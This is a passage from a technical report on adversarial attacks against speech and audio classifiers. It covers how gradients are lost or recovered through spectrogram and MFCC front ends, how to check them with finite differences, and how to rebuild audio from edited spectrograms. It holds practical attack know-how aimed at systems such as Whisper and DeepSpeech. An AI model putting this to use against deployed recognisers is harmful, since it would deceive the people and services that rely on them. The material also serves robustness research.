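The floor also creates flat regions that take up volume in the input space. The function is differentiable there, but its gradient is zero, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change the input.

This report calls a front end differentiable if it is smooth except at kinks that take up no volume and is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it is continuous and its slope is bounded on any bounded range of inputs. The floored log-mel spectrogram meets this definition, so the slopes along a straight path between two recordings add up to the difference between their spectrograms. "Differentiable almost everywhere" would be too weak a definition because it also covers rounding. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its slopes along a path from 0 to 10 add up to zero, although the output changes by 10.

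### Two papers from January 2018

In January 2018, two research groups published targeted attacks on speech models and disagreed on this question. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) wrote that the layers that compute the spectrogram and the MFCCs are "not differentiable" and that there is no efficient way to compute a gradient through them. They concluded that gradient attacks from image recognition could not be applied directly to recognisers that use MFCCs.

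They used a genetic algorithm instead, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with copies of a recording, each with random noise added to some of its samples. In each round, it picks pairs of copies, favoring those to which the model gives the highest probability of the target word. It mixes each pair sample by sample to produce new copies, and occasionally adds more noise. The noise affects only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample can change by more than 255.

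Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small network that recognises single words such as "yes" and "stop". They tried to make it classify each of 500 one-second clips as nine other words in turn, with at most 500 rounds per attempt. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. Twenty-three listeners then labelled 1,500 of the successful clips and chose the original word for 89% of them. For an attacker who knows the model, Alzantot and colleagues suggest altering the MFCCs and then reconstructing a sound from them, which would again avoid differentiating the front end.

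Carlini and Wagner did differentiate through this conversion, and their attack made DeepSpeech output every target phrase they tried. They acknowledge that earlier work had found this step difficult. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) describes one such case, in which researchers using a general attack method could not backpropagate through the conversion and so produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial audio.

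Carlini and Wagner were right about the mathematics, as the formula and the four-sample example show. Alzantot and colleagues were probably describing a real obstacle, though, since their target ran in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They also correctly observe that training a recogniser doesn't require this gradient, because the recogniser takes the MFCCs as input. People who build recognisers therefore had little reason to write a backward pass for the front end.

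### What TensorFlow's missing gradient means

TensorFlow's documentation has a table showing which low-level operations have a registered gradient, meaning a rule for the backward pass. The table marks `AudioSpectrogram` and `Mfcc` as having none. Each is a compiled operation that performs several steps of the front end. The table for TensorFlow 2.0 marks them the same way.

Models that use these operations were common. According to Lightrun's *Implement ops for converted audio models*, a copy of a bug report, a model built with TensorFlow's "Simple Audio Recognition" tutorial contains both. Alzantot and colleagues probably attacked the tutorial's model or a similar one.

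The same table has a tick for every operation needed to build the front end from smaller parts, including the Fourier transform of a real signal (`RFFT`), the absolute value of a complex number, the square, matrix multiplication, the logarithm and the maximum. A programmer who composes the pipeline from these operations gets the gradient automatically. Calling the compiled operation instead gives an error, even when it computes the same mathematical function.

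A function marked with a cross in the table may still have a derivative. According to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.no_gradient*, programmers who add an operation that isn't differentiable, such as one that returns the number of elements in an array, should declare this. If an operation has a well-defined gradient that nobody has implemented yet, they should declare nothing, and requesting the gradient must produce an error. The spectrogram and MFCC operations have neither a declared gradient nor a declaration that they aren't differentiable.

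A tick doesn't guarantee a useful gradient either. The array-size operation has a tick because declaring an operation non-differentiable counts as registering it. `Round` and `Floor` also have ticks, but their true derivative is zero almost everywhere.

TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* demonstrates the error with an operation that adjusts image contrast, which could have a gradient but doesn't. It suggests either writing and registering the missing gradient rule or rebuilding the function from other operations. TensorFlow's *Module* page on signal processing lists functions that suit the second approach, including those for framing, the Hann window, the mel matrix and converting log-mel values to MFCCs.

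In another example, DeepSpeech lost its gradient in a software update, although its front end still computed MFCCs from a waveform. According to the README of Carlini and Wagner's attack code, the code runs with DeepSpeech 0.4.1, but large parts of one file would need rewriting for version 0.5.1, which uses TensorFlow's compiled feature extraction. In Lightrun's *[DeepSpeech >= 0.5.x] C++ MFCC implementation*, a copy of another bug report, a user ran into this problem and concluded that someone would have to register a gradient for the compiled operation.

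### Where gradients still get lost

Today, the gradient most commonly breaks at a feature extractor written in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. NumPy does not record operations for a backward pass. TensorFlow's guide shows that when one step of a calculation uses NumPy, the forward result is correct but the gradient comes back as `None`, Python's marker for a missing value.

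Hugging Face's feature extractor for Whisper works this way. One version uses NumPy throughout. Another calls PyTorch's STFT and can run on a GPU, but it also starts from a NumPy array and converts its result back into one. The user can request the features as a PyTorch array and differentiate the loss with respect to it, which gives $g_m[i]$. The gradient goes no further back because PyTorch has no record of how the array was computed from the waveform.

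OpenAI's original Whisper code does keep that record, because its log-mel function does every step in PyTorch, and both its input and output are PyTorch arrays. Hugging Face's developers designed their version to match its values to within $10^{-5}$, so an attacker on a system that uses Hugging Face's extractor can calculate the gradient with OpenAI's function and play the finished recording to the actual system. PyTorch's audio library is another option. In the forum thread *Mel Spectrogram in torchaudio backprop*, a user asks whether the library's mel spectrogram is differentiable and is told that it should be, because it relies on PyTorch's STFT.

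Even code written entirely in PyTorch can lose the gradient if it runs in the wrong mode. In no-grad mode, PyTorch computes as if no input required a gradient. Inference mode goes further to save time, and its results can't be used in later calculations that need gradients. PyTorch's documentation recommends inference mode for data processing and model evaluation, which usually include the front end in a finished product. An attacker who has the code can switch the mode off.

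Loading data through TensorFlow's dataset iterators or queues causes a similar break. They keep an internal state, and TensorFlow can access only their current contents, so the gradient stops there.

Reading a sound file also stops the gradient, but this hardly matters for an uncompressed file. TensorFlow's `DecodeWav` operation, which converts a 16-bit file into floating-point numbers, has no registered gradient. The conversion amounts to dividing every sample by 32,768, and an attacker can do it once and treat the decoded samples as the input. The missing gradient does matter if the victim's system compresses the sound into a lossy format such as MP3 before recognising it, but attackers can then use a substitute for the gradient.

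Writing the file at the end rounds every sample to an integer. TensorFlow doesn't compute gradients through integers, and the true gradient of the rounding would be zero anyway. The usual solution is to run the attack on real numbers and round only the result. If a perturbation moves each sample by about 10 units, the rounding error is about 31 dB weaker than the perturbation and will rarely matter, but rounding restores the original recording exactly if every sample moves by less than half a unit. The fast gradient sign method avoids the problem when $\varepsilon$ is a whole number, because integer samples then stay integers. In all cases, the attacker should test the saved file.

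Rebuilding a front end creates a subtler problem, since the copy may not match the original. The user who reported DeepSpeech's missing gradient tried to replace the compiled operations with TensorFlow's differentiable ones and printed the results for the same recording. The spectrograms agreed to about six digits. The MFCCs did not:

| Coefficient | Compiled version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
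| 0 | −9.54 | −16.39 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 4.37 |
| 4 | 3.70 | 6.13 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 5.41 |

The difference must therefore arise after the spectrogram. The compiled version's four largest coefficients are 1.7 to 1.8 times as large in the rebuilt version. The compiled operation may take the square root of each power before applying the mel filters, which would make its logarithms roughly, but not exactly, half as large. The evidence on the Lightrun page is not enough to establish the cause.

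If the rebuilt version differs from the original, backpropagation runs without error but computes the gradient of the rebuilt version. An attack using that gradient may still succeed if the difference is small enough, but only a test on the original system can confirm this. Comparing the two versions' forward outputs first is quick and catches most mistakes of this type.

These failures look different to whoever runs the code.

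| What comes back | Typical cause |
|---|---|
| An error | a compiled operation with no registered gradient |
| `None` | NumPy, integers, a dataset iterator |
| All zeros | rounding, or cells below a hard floor |
| NaN | a logarithm or square root at zero |
| Plausible but wrong numbers | a rebuilt front end that doesn't match the original |

Errors and NaN gradients are hard to overlook. Zero or wrong gradients are more misleading, because the attack runs without an error but fails. A developer testing a model may conclude that it resists attacks, when the attack never had the right gradient.

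### Checking a gradient with finite differences

The way to detect such mistakes is to change the input slightly and see whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. The simplest version changes one sample by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_t) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_t$ is a vector with 1 at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The central difference is more accurate because it changes the sample in both directions:

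$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_t) - L(x - h\,e_t)}{2h}$$

In the four-sample example, the exact derivative of $\ln E[2]$ with respect to the first sample is 7/13, or 0.538462. With $h = 0.01$, the one-sided formula gives 0.538165 and the central formula gives 0.538461. The one-sided formula's error shrinks in proportion to $h$, and the central formula's error in proportion to $h^2$.

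Finite differences need only a function's outputs, so they also work on NumPy code and compiled operations. An attacker could in principle use them instead of backpropagation, but Taori and colleagues point out that a single gradient for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries to the model, one per sample. They use the method only when the transcript is already within two characters of the target, and they estimate the gradient for just 100 randomly chosen samples at a time.

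A test needs far fewer queries. Instead of changing samples one by one, choose a random direction $d$, such as a list of random plus and minus ones, and compare

$$\frac{L(x + h\,d) - L(x - h\,d)}{2h} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_t d_t\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]}$$

This takes two forward passes and involves every sample. For the direction (1, −1, 1, −1) in the toy example, the right-hand side is 16/13, or 1.2308, and the left-hand side with $h = 0.01$ is 1.2307. Errors in different samples could cancel in one direction by chance, so it is best to try several directions. Replacing the loss with a randomly weighted sum of the log-mel values tests the front end without the network.

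The value of $h$ must be small enough that the curve is nearly straight between the two points, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate the difference between the two losses. 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so with a loss near 1 and $h = 10^{-6}$, rounding the two losses can shift the estimate by about 0.06. With 64-bit numbers the shift is around $10^{-10}$. Quiet passages need an especially small $h$ because the logarithm bends sharply there, so the test should use 64-bit numbers throughout. PyTorch's built-in function for such comparisons, `gradcheck`, is also meant for 64-bit inputs.

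Some mismatches appear even when the gradient is correct. Dithering makes the two losses differ even when $h$ is zero, so the tester has to switch it off or fix the random seed. If a cell crosses a floor between $x - hd$ and $x + hd$, the central difference averages the slopes on the two sides of the kink. This second kind of mismatch usually disappears with a smaller $h$ or a slightly different recording.

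The pattern of a real mismatch often points to its cause. If only samples near the start and end are wrong, the backward pass probably mishandles the padding. If every value is off by the same factor, the scaling of the inverse FFT is probably the cause. Library functions for real signals mirror the bins, which doubles nearly all of them, and then divide by the frame length. Using such a function in a handwritten backward pass with 400-sample frames makes the gradient about 200 times too small. This would affect any method that uses the gradient's size, but not the sign method.

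The logarithm provides another check that needs no extra forward pass. Making a recording louder by a small fraction $\eta$ raises every natural-log energy by about $2\eta$, so when all cells are above the floor,

$$\sum_t x[t]\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[t]} = 2\sum_{m,i} g_m[i]$$

In the toy example, the left-hand side is (3 × 7 − 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 7)/13 = 2, and the right-hand side is also 2, because the only nonzero $g$ is 1. For Whisper's output, the factor 2 becomes 0.217. The rule still holds for cells at the relative floor, because they rise with the loudest cell, but not for cells at the absolute floor.

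A gradient can pass all these tests and still be useless for an attack. When cells lie below a fixed floor, backpropagation and finite differences both correctly give zero. Only a finite-difference step $h$ large enough to lift the cells above the floor can show whether the floor is masking an effect that the attack could use.

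## In what sense a log-mel spectrogram is an image

The order of the numbers in a log-mel spectrogram makes no difference when computing a gradient. But their arrangement in rows and columns matters for the network that processes them, because many sound classifiers use designs, and even trained weights, that engineers first developed for photographs.

### What the array shares with a greyscale picture

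With Whisper's settings, one second of sound becomes a grid of 80 rows and 100 columns. Each cell holds one real number, just as each pixel of a greyscale picture has one brightness. Whisper's values also have a limited range of at most 2 units, which correspond to 80 dB. If that range were stored as an ordinary 8-bit picture, each of the 255 steps from black to white would be 0.31 dB.

Neighbouring cells usually have similar values, and the places where they differ form shapes. The burst of a "t" raises the values in many frequency bands at once and makes a vertical edge. The lower harmonics of a held vowel make thin horizontal ridges. Formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, make broader bright stripes that bend as the tongue and lips move.

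The bright colours in published spectrograms come from the plotting software, not the data. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* that the colours depend on the software and even its version. They see no logical reason to give a network the coloured image, which can triple the computation in its first stage.

### How networks process the array

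A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the array. For a spectrogram $S$ with band $i$ and frame $m$, a 3-by-3 kernel $K$ computes

$$Y[i,m] = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K[a,b]\;S[i+a,\,m+b]$$

If the kernel's left column is all −1, its middle column all 0 and its right column all 1, it outputs 0 for a steady sound. It outputs 1.5 for an onset that raises three neighbouring bands by 20 dB, which is 0.5 on Whisper's scale. Rotated by 90 degrees, the same kernel responds to the upper and lower edges of a harmonic. Kernels like these also detect edges in photographs.

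A patch-based transformer cuts the array into squares instead. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which divides a 128-band log-mel spectrogram of ten seconds of sound into 1,212 overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells. One matrix turns the 256 values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The transformer layers then combine information from all the patches.

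Whisper processes the array less like an image. Its first layer slides kernels along the time axis only, and each kernel covers all 80 bands, with separate weights for each band. The bands therefore act as channels, like red, green and blue in a colour photograph, and the array is equivalent to an image one pixel high with 80 channels.

### How well training on photographs transfers

Developers often start a sound classifier from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To reuse such weights, Gong and colleagues had to average those for the three colour channels, since a spectrogram has only one channel. They also had to cut and stretch the photo model's 24-by-24 grid of position vectors to fit the spectrogram's 12 rows of about 100 patches. Replacing the position vectors with random ones lowered the score with a small training set from 0.347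 to 0.305, so even the spatial layout learned from photographs was useful.

The score is mean average precision on AudioSet, a collection of about two million labelled ten-second YouTube clips. The table compares starting from random weights with starting from weights trained on photos, for this model and two convolutional networks, one from *PSLA* (2021) and one from *Adapting a ConvNeXt model to audio classification on AudioSet* (2023).

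| Network | Training clips | Random start | Photo start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PSLA* | 22,000 | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Gong and colleagues | 22,000 | 0.148 | 0.347 |
| *PSLA* | 2 million | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2 million | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| *Adapting a ConvNeXt model* | 2 million | 0.462 | about 0.47 |

Pretraining on photographs had already helped convolutional networks classify sound before these papers. In *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020) combined several networks that started from ImageNet weights and reached 92.9% accuracy on ESC-50, a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound.

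The advantage of pretraining on photos shrinks as the amount of audio grows. *Audio classification with Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings* (2023) reports that models pretrained on photos are clearly ahead during the first few passes through the data, but that randomly initialized models often end up level or only slightly behind.

Training on unlabelled audio can replace the photographs. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoders that Listen*, hid 80% of each spectrogram's patches and trained a network to fill them in. After further training with labels, this network scored 0.473 on the full AudioSet, against 0.459 for the better of two versions that started from photographs alone. With this much audio, also training on photographs makes little difference. Using photographs first and unlabelled audio second gave 0.471 at best, while *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked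 Autoencoder* (2022), which trains on sound and video together, reports a gain of 0.01 from ImageNet weights.

Pretraining on photographs still helps when recordings are scarce. In *Masked Autoencoders with Limited Data*, Liu, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network to identify animal species from about 137,000 recordings. Its accuracy was 37.1% when it started from random weights, 57.7% from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, and 57.5% from weights trained on unlabelled AudioSet clips. Only a model trained on a much larger collection of bird recordings did clearly better, at 62.8%.

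These gains require further training on sound. In *No Free Lunch from Audio Pretraining in Bioacoustics*, Chen and Yang (2025) measured how well networks group animal sounds of the same class, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before any training on sound, a photo-trained network scored at most 0.34 on any of ten datasets. Afterwards it scored up to 0.92 and was the best of eleven models on three of the five datasets that involve finding calls among background noise. Photo-trained weights therefore seem to represent sound poorly until they are trained on it, though they are a good starting point for that training.

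General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, allow a more literal test. In *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers*, Dixit, Heller and Donahue (2024) showed GPT-4o pictures of spectrograms along with labelled examples. It assigned 59% of the sounds to the right one of ten classes, compared with 10% expected from guessing. In *Seeing isn't Hearing*, Loakman, James and Lin (2025) found speech much harder for such models, which rarely beat chance at picking the right transcription of a spoken word from four similar ones, even after training on the task. The overall shape of a dog's bark is apparently easier to recognise in a picture than the details that distinguish two similar words.

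### Why image attack formulas run unchanged

The fast gradient sign method and its iterated form need only an array, a gradient and a limit on the change per cell, whatever the cells represent. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) applied both directly to mel spectrograms, and the iterated form cut a music classifier's accuracy from 81.9% to 12.1%. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) kept the pixel-value limits of 8-bit images, 0 and 255.

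The limit has a different physical meaning for a spectrogram, though. A common limit for photographs is 8 of the 255 brightness steps. On a scale that covers 80 dB, this equals 2.5 dB, and an increase of that size multiplies a cell's energy by about 1.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, the same limit allows ten million times as much added energy in a cell with an energy of 10 as in one with $10^{-6}$.

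### Moving a pattern up changes the sound

A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and still be a cat. In a log-mel spectrogram, a word stays the same when its pattern moves along the time axis, but moving the pattern up the frequency axis does not produce the same word, even at a higher pitch. For example, if a voice has harmonics at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, moving its pattern up by five of the 80 bands under the HTK formula puts them at 351, 585 and 819 Hz, and the upper two are no longer whole multiples of the lowest.

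Resizing fails for a similar reason. McLoughlin and colleagues note that enlarging an object in a photograph makes it look closer, while enlarging a pattern in a spectrogram changes its duration and frequency range.

This matters to model designers because a convolution uses the same kernel at every height. *Frequency Dynamic Convolution* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead varies the kernel with frequency by mixing a few basic kernels in different proportions for each row. This improved the detection score for household sounds by 6.3% over the ordinary network. Designers also have to be careful when they alter existing training examples to create more. Flipping or rotating a photograph is often harmless, but it ruins the information in a spectrogram, as Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding of Frequency Dependence on Sound Event Detection*.

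It makes no difference to an attacker who uses gradients, because the attack changes each cell's value in place and the gradient already reflects how the network treats that cell's row.

### One sound occupies distant rows

The parts of an object in a photograph are usually next to each other. A voice at 200 Hz has its first harmonic near band 8 and its tenth near band 43, with other sounds possibly showing in between. A 3-by-3 kernel covers three bands, and each further layer of such kernels adds two, so it would take 18 layers to cover both harmonics at once. (Most networks need fewer because they shrink the array between layers.)

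Designers have tried several remedies. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, used kernels 400 frequency bins high and 4 frames wide. *HarmoF0* (2022), a pitch estimator, uses kernels with gaps that match the distances between harmonics. This requires a logarithmic frequency axis, on which the distance from harmonic $k$ to the next is

$$d_k = Q\log_2\frac{k+1}{k}$$

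where $Q$ is the number of rows per octave. With 48 rows per octave, the first four distances are 48, 28, 20 and 15 rows at any pitch. On the mel axis they depend on the pitch. The first two harmonics are about 3.8 bands apart for a voice at 100 Hz and 6.5 for one at 200 Hz. *Harmonica* (2026), a music transcription model, shifts copies of the array by the harmonic distances and combines them, which takes 28.5% fewer parameters in those layers than an earlier method.

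The benefit is less clear outside pitch-related tasks. The tutorial *Music Classification* (2021) reports that a network built around harmonics performed about as well as ordinary ones. Gong and colleagues tested patches that covered all 128 bands and two frames. Without pretraining, these scored 0.154, while square patches with the same number of cells scored 0.143. The square patches reached 0.336 with weights pretrained on photos, but no such weights existed for the tall patches.

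Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, used one transformer for pictures, video and sound, with weights that come from training on images and text. They argue that cutting a spectrogram into square image patches breaks up its harmonics, so they put Whisper-style kernels covering all the bands in front of the transformer. Given a caption, the model ranked the right recording first 42.2% of the time, against 41.7% for the best audio-only model in their comparison. The lead means little, because they adjusted their model's scores for the audio tests, but the result shows that most of an image network can process sound if the first layer is different.

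Spread-out harmonics are no obstacle to an attacker. Backpropagation gives the derivative for every cell, however far apart the cells are.

### Simultaneous sounds add up

In a photograph, a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. Wyse (2017) calls sounds "transparent" in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, because several can have energy at the same frequency. If two unrelated sounds have energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ in a cell, the mixture has about $E_1 + E_2$ on average.

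The logarithm makes this difference smaller than it seems. Adding a second sound of equal energy raises the cell's value by 3 dB, but a sound 10 dB quieter raises it by only 0.4 dB, and one 20 dB quieter by 0.04 dB. The louder sound almost hides the quieter one within that cell. Which sound is louder can change from one cell to the next, so a voice may cover the music at the voice's harmonics but leave the music visible between those harmonics. The main consequence for a designer is that a clip can need several labels, as many photographs do.

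An attacker who plays a sound into a room can only add to the sound already there, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can cover a bright object with a dark sticker. An added tone weakens an existing one only if its crests fall close to the other's troughs, and at 1,000 Hz a timing error of a quarter of a millisecond is enough to prevent that. Raising a quiet cell is easier because a loud enough sound does it at any phase. An attacker who edits a file controls the timing exactly, so they can lower cells as well as raise them.

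### Neighbouring cells are not independent

Neighbouring cells in a spectrogram are computed partly from the same data, because the frames and filters overlap, so they can't always be changed independently. Neighbouring pixels in a picture are often similar, but an editor can set each one to any value and still have a valid picture.

The repetition in a log-mel spectrogram makes little difference to model designers, because photographs are also full of repetition. Huang and colleagues found that training worked best with 80% of the spectrogram patches hidden, close to the 75% that is usual for photographs. The repetition matters a great deal to an attacker who changes the array directly, because the altered array may not correspond to any sound. Kereliuk and colleagues noted in 2015 that an image attack needs special care before its output can become valid audio.

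### Small changes to the eye and to the ear

Limits on pixel changes are meant to keep an attack invisible, but a change that is hard to see may be easy to hear. Listeners can detect a steady tone moving from 220 to 223 Hz, but this shift changes the Fourier bins around the tone by at most about 2 dB, or seven of the 255 brightness steps. A 10,000 Hz tone added to a high-quality recording is audible to most people but leaves no trace in Whisper's spectrogram, because the front end removes it when resampling the sound to 16 kHz.

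A change can also be obvious in the picture but hard to hear. If an attacker raises a few silent cells from 80 dB to 60 dB below the loudest one, they become 64 steps brighter, a quarter of the full range. At normal listening volume, the background noise of the room would usually mask the added sound.

A designer who only wants accurate classification can mostly ignore this mismatch. It matters more to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because a limit on brightness changes may rule out inaudible changes and allow plainly audible ones.

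## Changing the picture and changing the sound

Most systems accept only sound, so an attacker who edits a log-mel spectrogram directly still needs a recording that the front end will turn into the edited array, or into an array close enough to have the same effect.

### Consistent and inconsistent arrays

With Whisper's settings, the STFT turns the 16,000 samples in one second of sound into 40,000 real numbers. Marafioti and colleagues call an array consistent if it is the STFT of some waveform, and inconsistent otherwise. They use the same terms for arrays of magnitudes.

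Because the STFT is linear, the consistent arrays form a 16,000-dimensional subspace of the 40,000-dimensional space, much as a plane lies in three-dimensional space. If someone adds independent random changes to every cell, on average 40% of the squared change lies in the subspace, and no change to the sound can produce the other 60%.

Discarding the phase leaves 20,100 magnitudes per second, still more than the waveform's 16,000 samples, so not every array of magnitudes corresponds to a sound. For example, no sound has a power spectrogram with one bright column and zeros everywhere else, because every sample in that frame also belongs to at least one neighbouring frame. The closest a real sound can get is a click at the centre of the frame, which also appears about 20 dB weaker in both neighbouring columns.

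The mel array has only 8,000 numbers per second, so this counting argument doesn't apply to it as a whole, but it does apply at low frequencies. A strip of spectrum $B$ hertz wide can carry at most $2B$ independent numbers per second, which is why sound up to 8,000 Hz takes 16,000 samples per second. Each mel band has 100 values per second, so where bands are less than 50 Hz apart, the array has more values than can vary independently. With 80 bands under the HTK formula, this happens below about 900 Hz; with 128 bands, it happens below about 1,900 Hz. At higher frequencies a suitable waveform may exist, but the attacker still has to find it.

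Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, derived the exact conditions that a set of complex numbers must meet to be the STFT of a real signal. A simpler test is to apply the inverse STFT and then the STFT, which leaves a consistent array unchanged and replaces an inconsistent one with the nearest consistent array. *Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* compares this replacement to smoothing along both the time and frequency axes. An attack pattern whose sign alternates from cell to cell is therefore likely to lose much of its strength.

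The three-sample waveform (5, 2, 1) is enough to show this. With frames of two samples, a hop of one and no window, the frames are (5, 2) and (2, 1). The DFT of each frame consists of the sum and difference of its two samples. Suppose an attacker raises the second frame's sum from 3 to 5.

| Array | Frame 1 sum | Frame 1 difference | Frame 2 sum | Frame 2 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFT of (5, 2, 1) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
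| Edited array | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| STFT of (5, 2.5, 2) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| STFT of (5, 2, 3) | 7 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

In the edited array, the middle sample is 2 in the first frame and 3 in the second. The inverse STFT averages the two values and returns (5, 2.5, 2). The cell the attacker edited increases by 1.5 instead of 2, and each of the other three cells changes by 0.5.

But if the model receives only magnitudes, signs don't matter, and the waveform (5, 2, 3) has exactly the magnitudes the attacker wanted. To find it, the attacker has to choose the right signs or, in a real STFT, the right phases.

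### Rebuilding a waveform from magnitudes

The usual method is the Griffin–Lim algorithm, published in 1984. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* describes its use in speech enhancement, where the phase is often very noisy or missing.

1. Combine the desired magnitudes with a guess at the phases.
2. Apply the inverse STFT to get a waveform.
3. Compute the STFT of that waveform. It is consistent, but its magnitudes differ from the desired ones.
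4. Keep the new phases, restore the desired magnitudes and return to step 2.

In symbols, each round is

$$X \leftarrow P_C\bigl(P_A(X)\bigr)$$

where $P_A$ replaces the magnitudes and $P_C$ is the inverse STFT followed by the STFT. Masuyama, Ueno and Ono (2023), in *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-Spectrogram Based on Bi-Level Consistency*, explain that this is a form of gradient descent on the squared difference between the magnitudes of $X$ and the desired ones.

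Like other gradient methods, the algorithm can get stuck. In the three-sample example, starting from the original signs, step 3 gives 7.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 0.5. All four are positive, so step 4 restores the same edited array, and the algorithm never reaches (5, 2, 3). Marafioti and colleagues ran an accelerated version for 100 rounds and found that significant further improvement would have taken many more rounds.

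The STFT of an unedited recording, with its phase, can be inverted to recover the recording. *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021), which uses Griffin–Lim in attacks on speech recognisers, calls the STFT non-invertible because edited magnitudes prevent a perfect inversion, though only the editing causes that failure.

### Inverting the mel filterbank

A log-mel array needs two more steps before Griffin–Lim can start. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, except in cells at the floor, whose original values are gone. The program then has to choose 201 values per frame that produce the given 80 band sums. librosa looks for the non-negative values $Y$ that come closest:

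$$\min_{Y \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert M Y - E \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the mel matrix and $E$ is the array of band sums. The solution is usually not unique, because the filterbank maps many different spectra to the same band sums. Masuyama and colleagues point out that this method also treats each frame separately, so the chosen magnitudes may be inconsistent before the search for phases begins.

They tested this two-stage method on 100 spoken sentences, with 1,024-sample frames and a hop of 256. The rebuilt speech scored 3.31 with 80 mel bands and 3.82 with 160 on PESQ, a speech quality measure on which a perfect copy scores about 4.5. Estimating magnitudes and phases together raised the scores to 3.68 and 4.06. These settings have a redundancy of 4, so the results would probably be worse with Whisper's redundancy of 2.5.

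Nobody had tampered with these spectrograms, so the inversion caused all of the damage. An attacker's perturbation has to survive the same process, which is why *WaveGuard* (2021) uses mel inversion as a defence.

### Two attacks on music spectrograms

Kereliuk and colleagues dealt with consistency during the attack. Their networks classified music by genre from plain STFT magnitudes, computed over 46-millisecond frames that overlapped by half. Each round of the attack had three steps.

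1. Change the magnitudes along the gradient to make a chosen genre more probable, and set any negative magnitude to zero.
2. Add the original recording's phases, apply the inverse STFT and the STFT, and keep the resulting magnitudes.
3. If the total change is too large, move the array part of the way back towards the original.

The second step is a single round of Griffin–Lim, which they found sufficient in practice. Averaging two magnitude arrays in the third step can reintroduce a slight inconsistency. The attack stopped when the network's confidence in the chosen genre reached a set level, or after 100 rounds.

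On a collection of Latin music, a network that took one frame as input and a convolutional network that took 100 both had an accuracy of 0.63. When the attack was set to make every answer wrong, with no effective limit on the size of the perturbations, the single-frame network's accuracy fell to 0.03 at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 0.21 under far stronger perturbations, with an average SNR of 9.6 dB. Kereliuk and colleagues did not find out why the two networks differed.

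In another test, they tried to make a single-frame network assign each of ten genres to the same recordings. They succeeded in all but one case, with an average SNR of 26.8 dB when they required 90% confidence. They describe the changes as audible but very minor, with the pitches, rhythm and lyrics intact.

Koerich and colleagues instead attacked the array as if it were an image and rebuilt the sound afterwards. They trained one convolutional network on STFT or mel arrays and another directly on waveforms, using 1,000 thirty-second clips from ten genres. The attacks used only the first network's gradients. To rebuild sound from STFT arrays, they reused the original recording's phases, but for the 64-band mel arrays they had to estimate the phases with Griffin–Lim.

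| Array | Attack | Accuracy on the array | SNR of rebuilt audio | Accuracy of the waveform network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFT | none | 75.84% | over 90 dB | 78.29% |
| STFT | fast gradient sign | 17.35% | 14.6 dB | 27.91% |
| STFT | iterated | 11.58% | 20.2 dB | 33.35% |
| mel | none | 81.87% | 8.7 dB | not tested |
| mel | fast gradient sign | 19.32% | 42.7 dB | not tested |
| mel | iterated | 12.09% | 44.2 dB | not tested |

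The waveform network scored 77.99% on the original recordings and about the same on clean audio rebuilt from STFT arrays, so rebuilding did not cause the drop to 27.91%. But the paper doesn't compare the perturbation with ordinary noise, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the adversarial pattern. At an SNR of 14.6 dB, the perturbation has about a thirtieth of the music's power, and random noise that loud might also have lowered the score. All four people in a small listening test heard differences, which most of them described as a small background noise.

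For mel arrays, Koerich and colleagues did not test the rebuilt audio, because even clean reconstructions were very noisy. The SNR of 8.7 dB may make these reconstructions seem noisier than they sound, because SNR is calculated sample by sample and includes harmless phase changes as noise. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording doesn't change how it sounds, but the SNR between the two versions is −6 dB.

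The values above 40 dB in the mel rows are also weak evidence of a subtle attack. They compare attacked audio with clean audio rebuilt in the same way, so they exclude reconstruction error. Koerich and colleagues call them misleading because the noisy reconstruction masks the perturbation. The inversion may also have removed most of the perturbation. The fall from 81.87% to 12.09% therefore applies only to the arrays.

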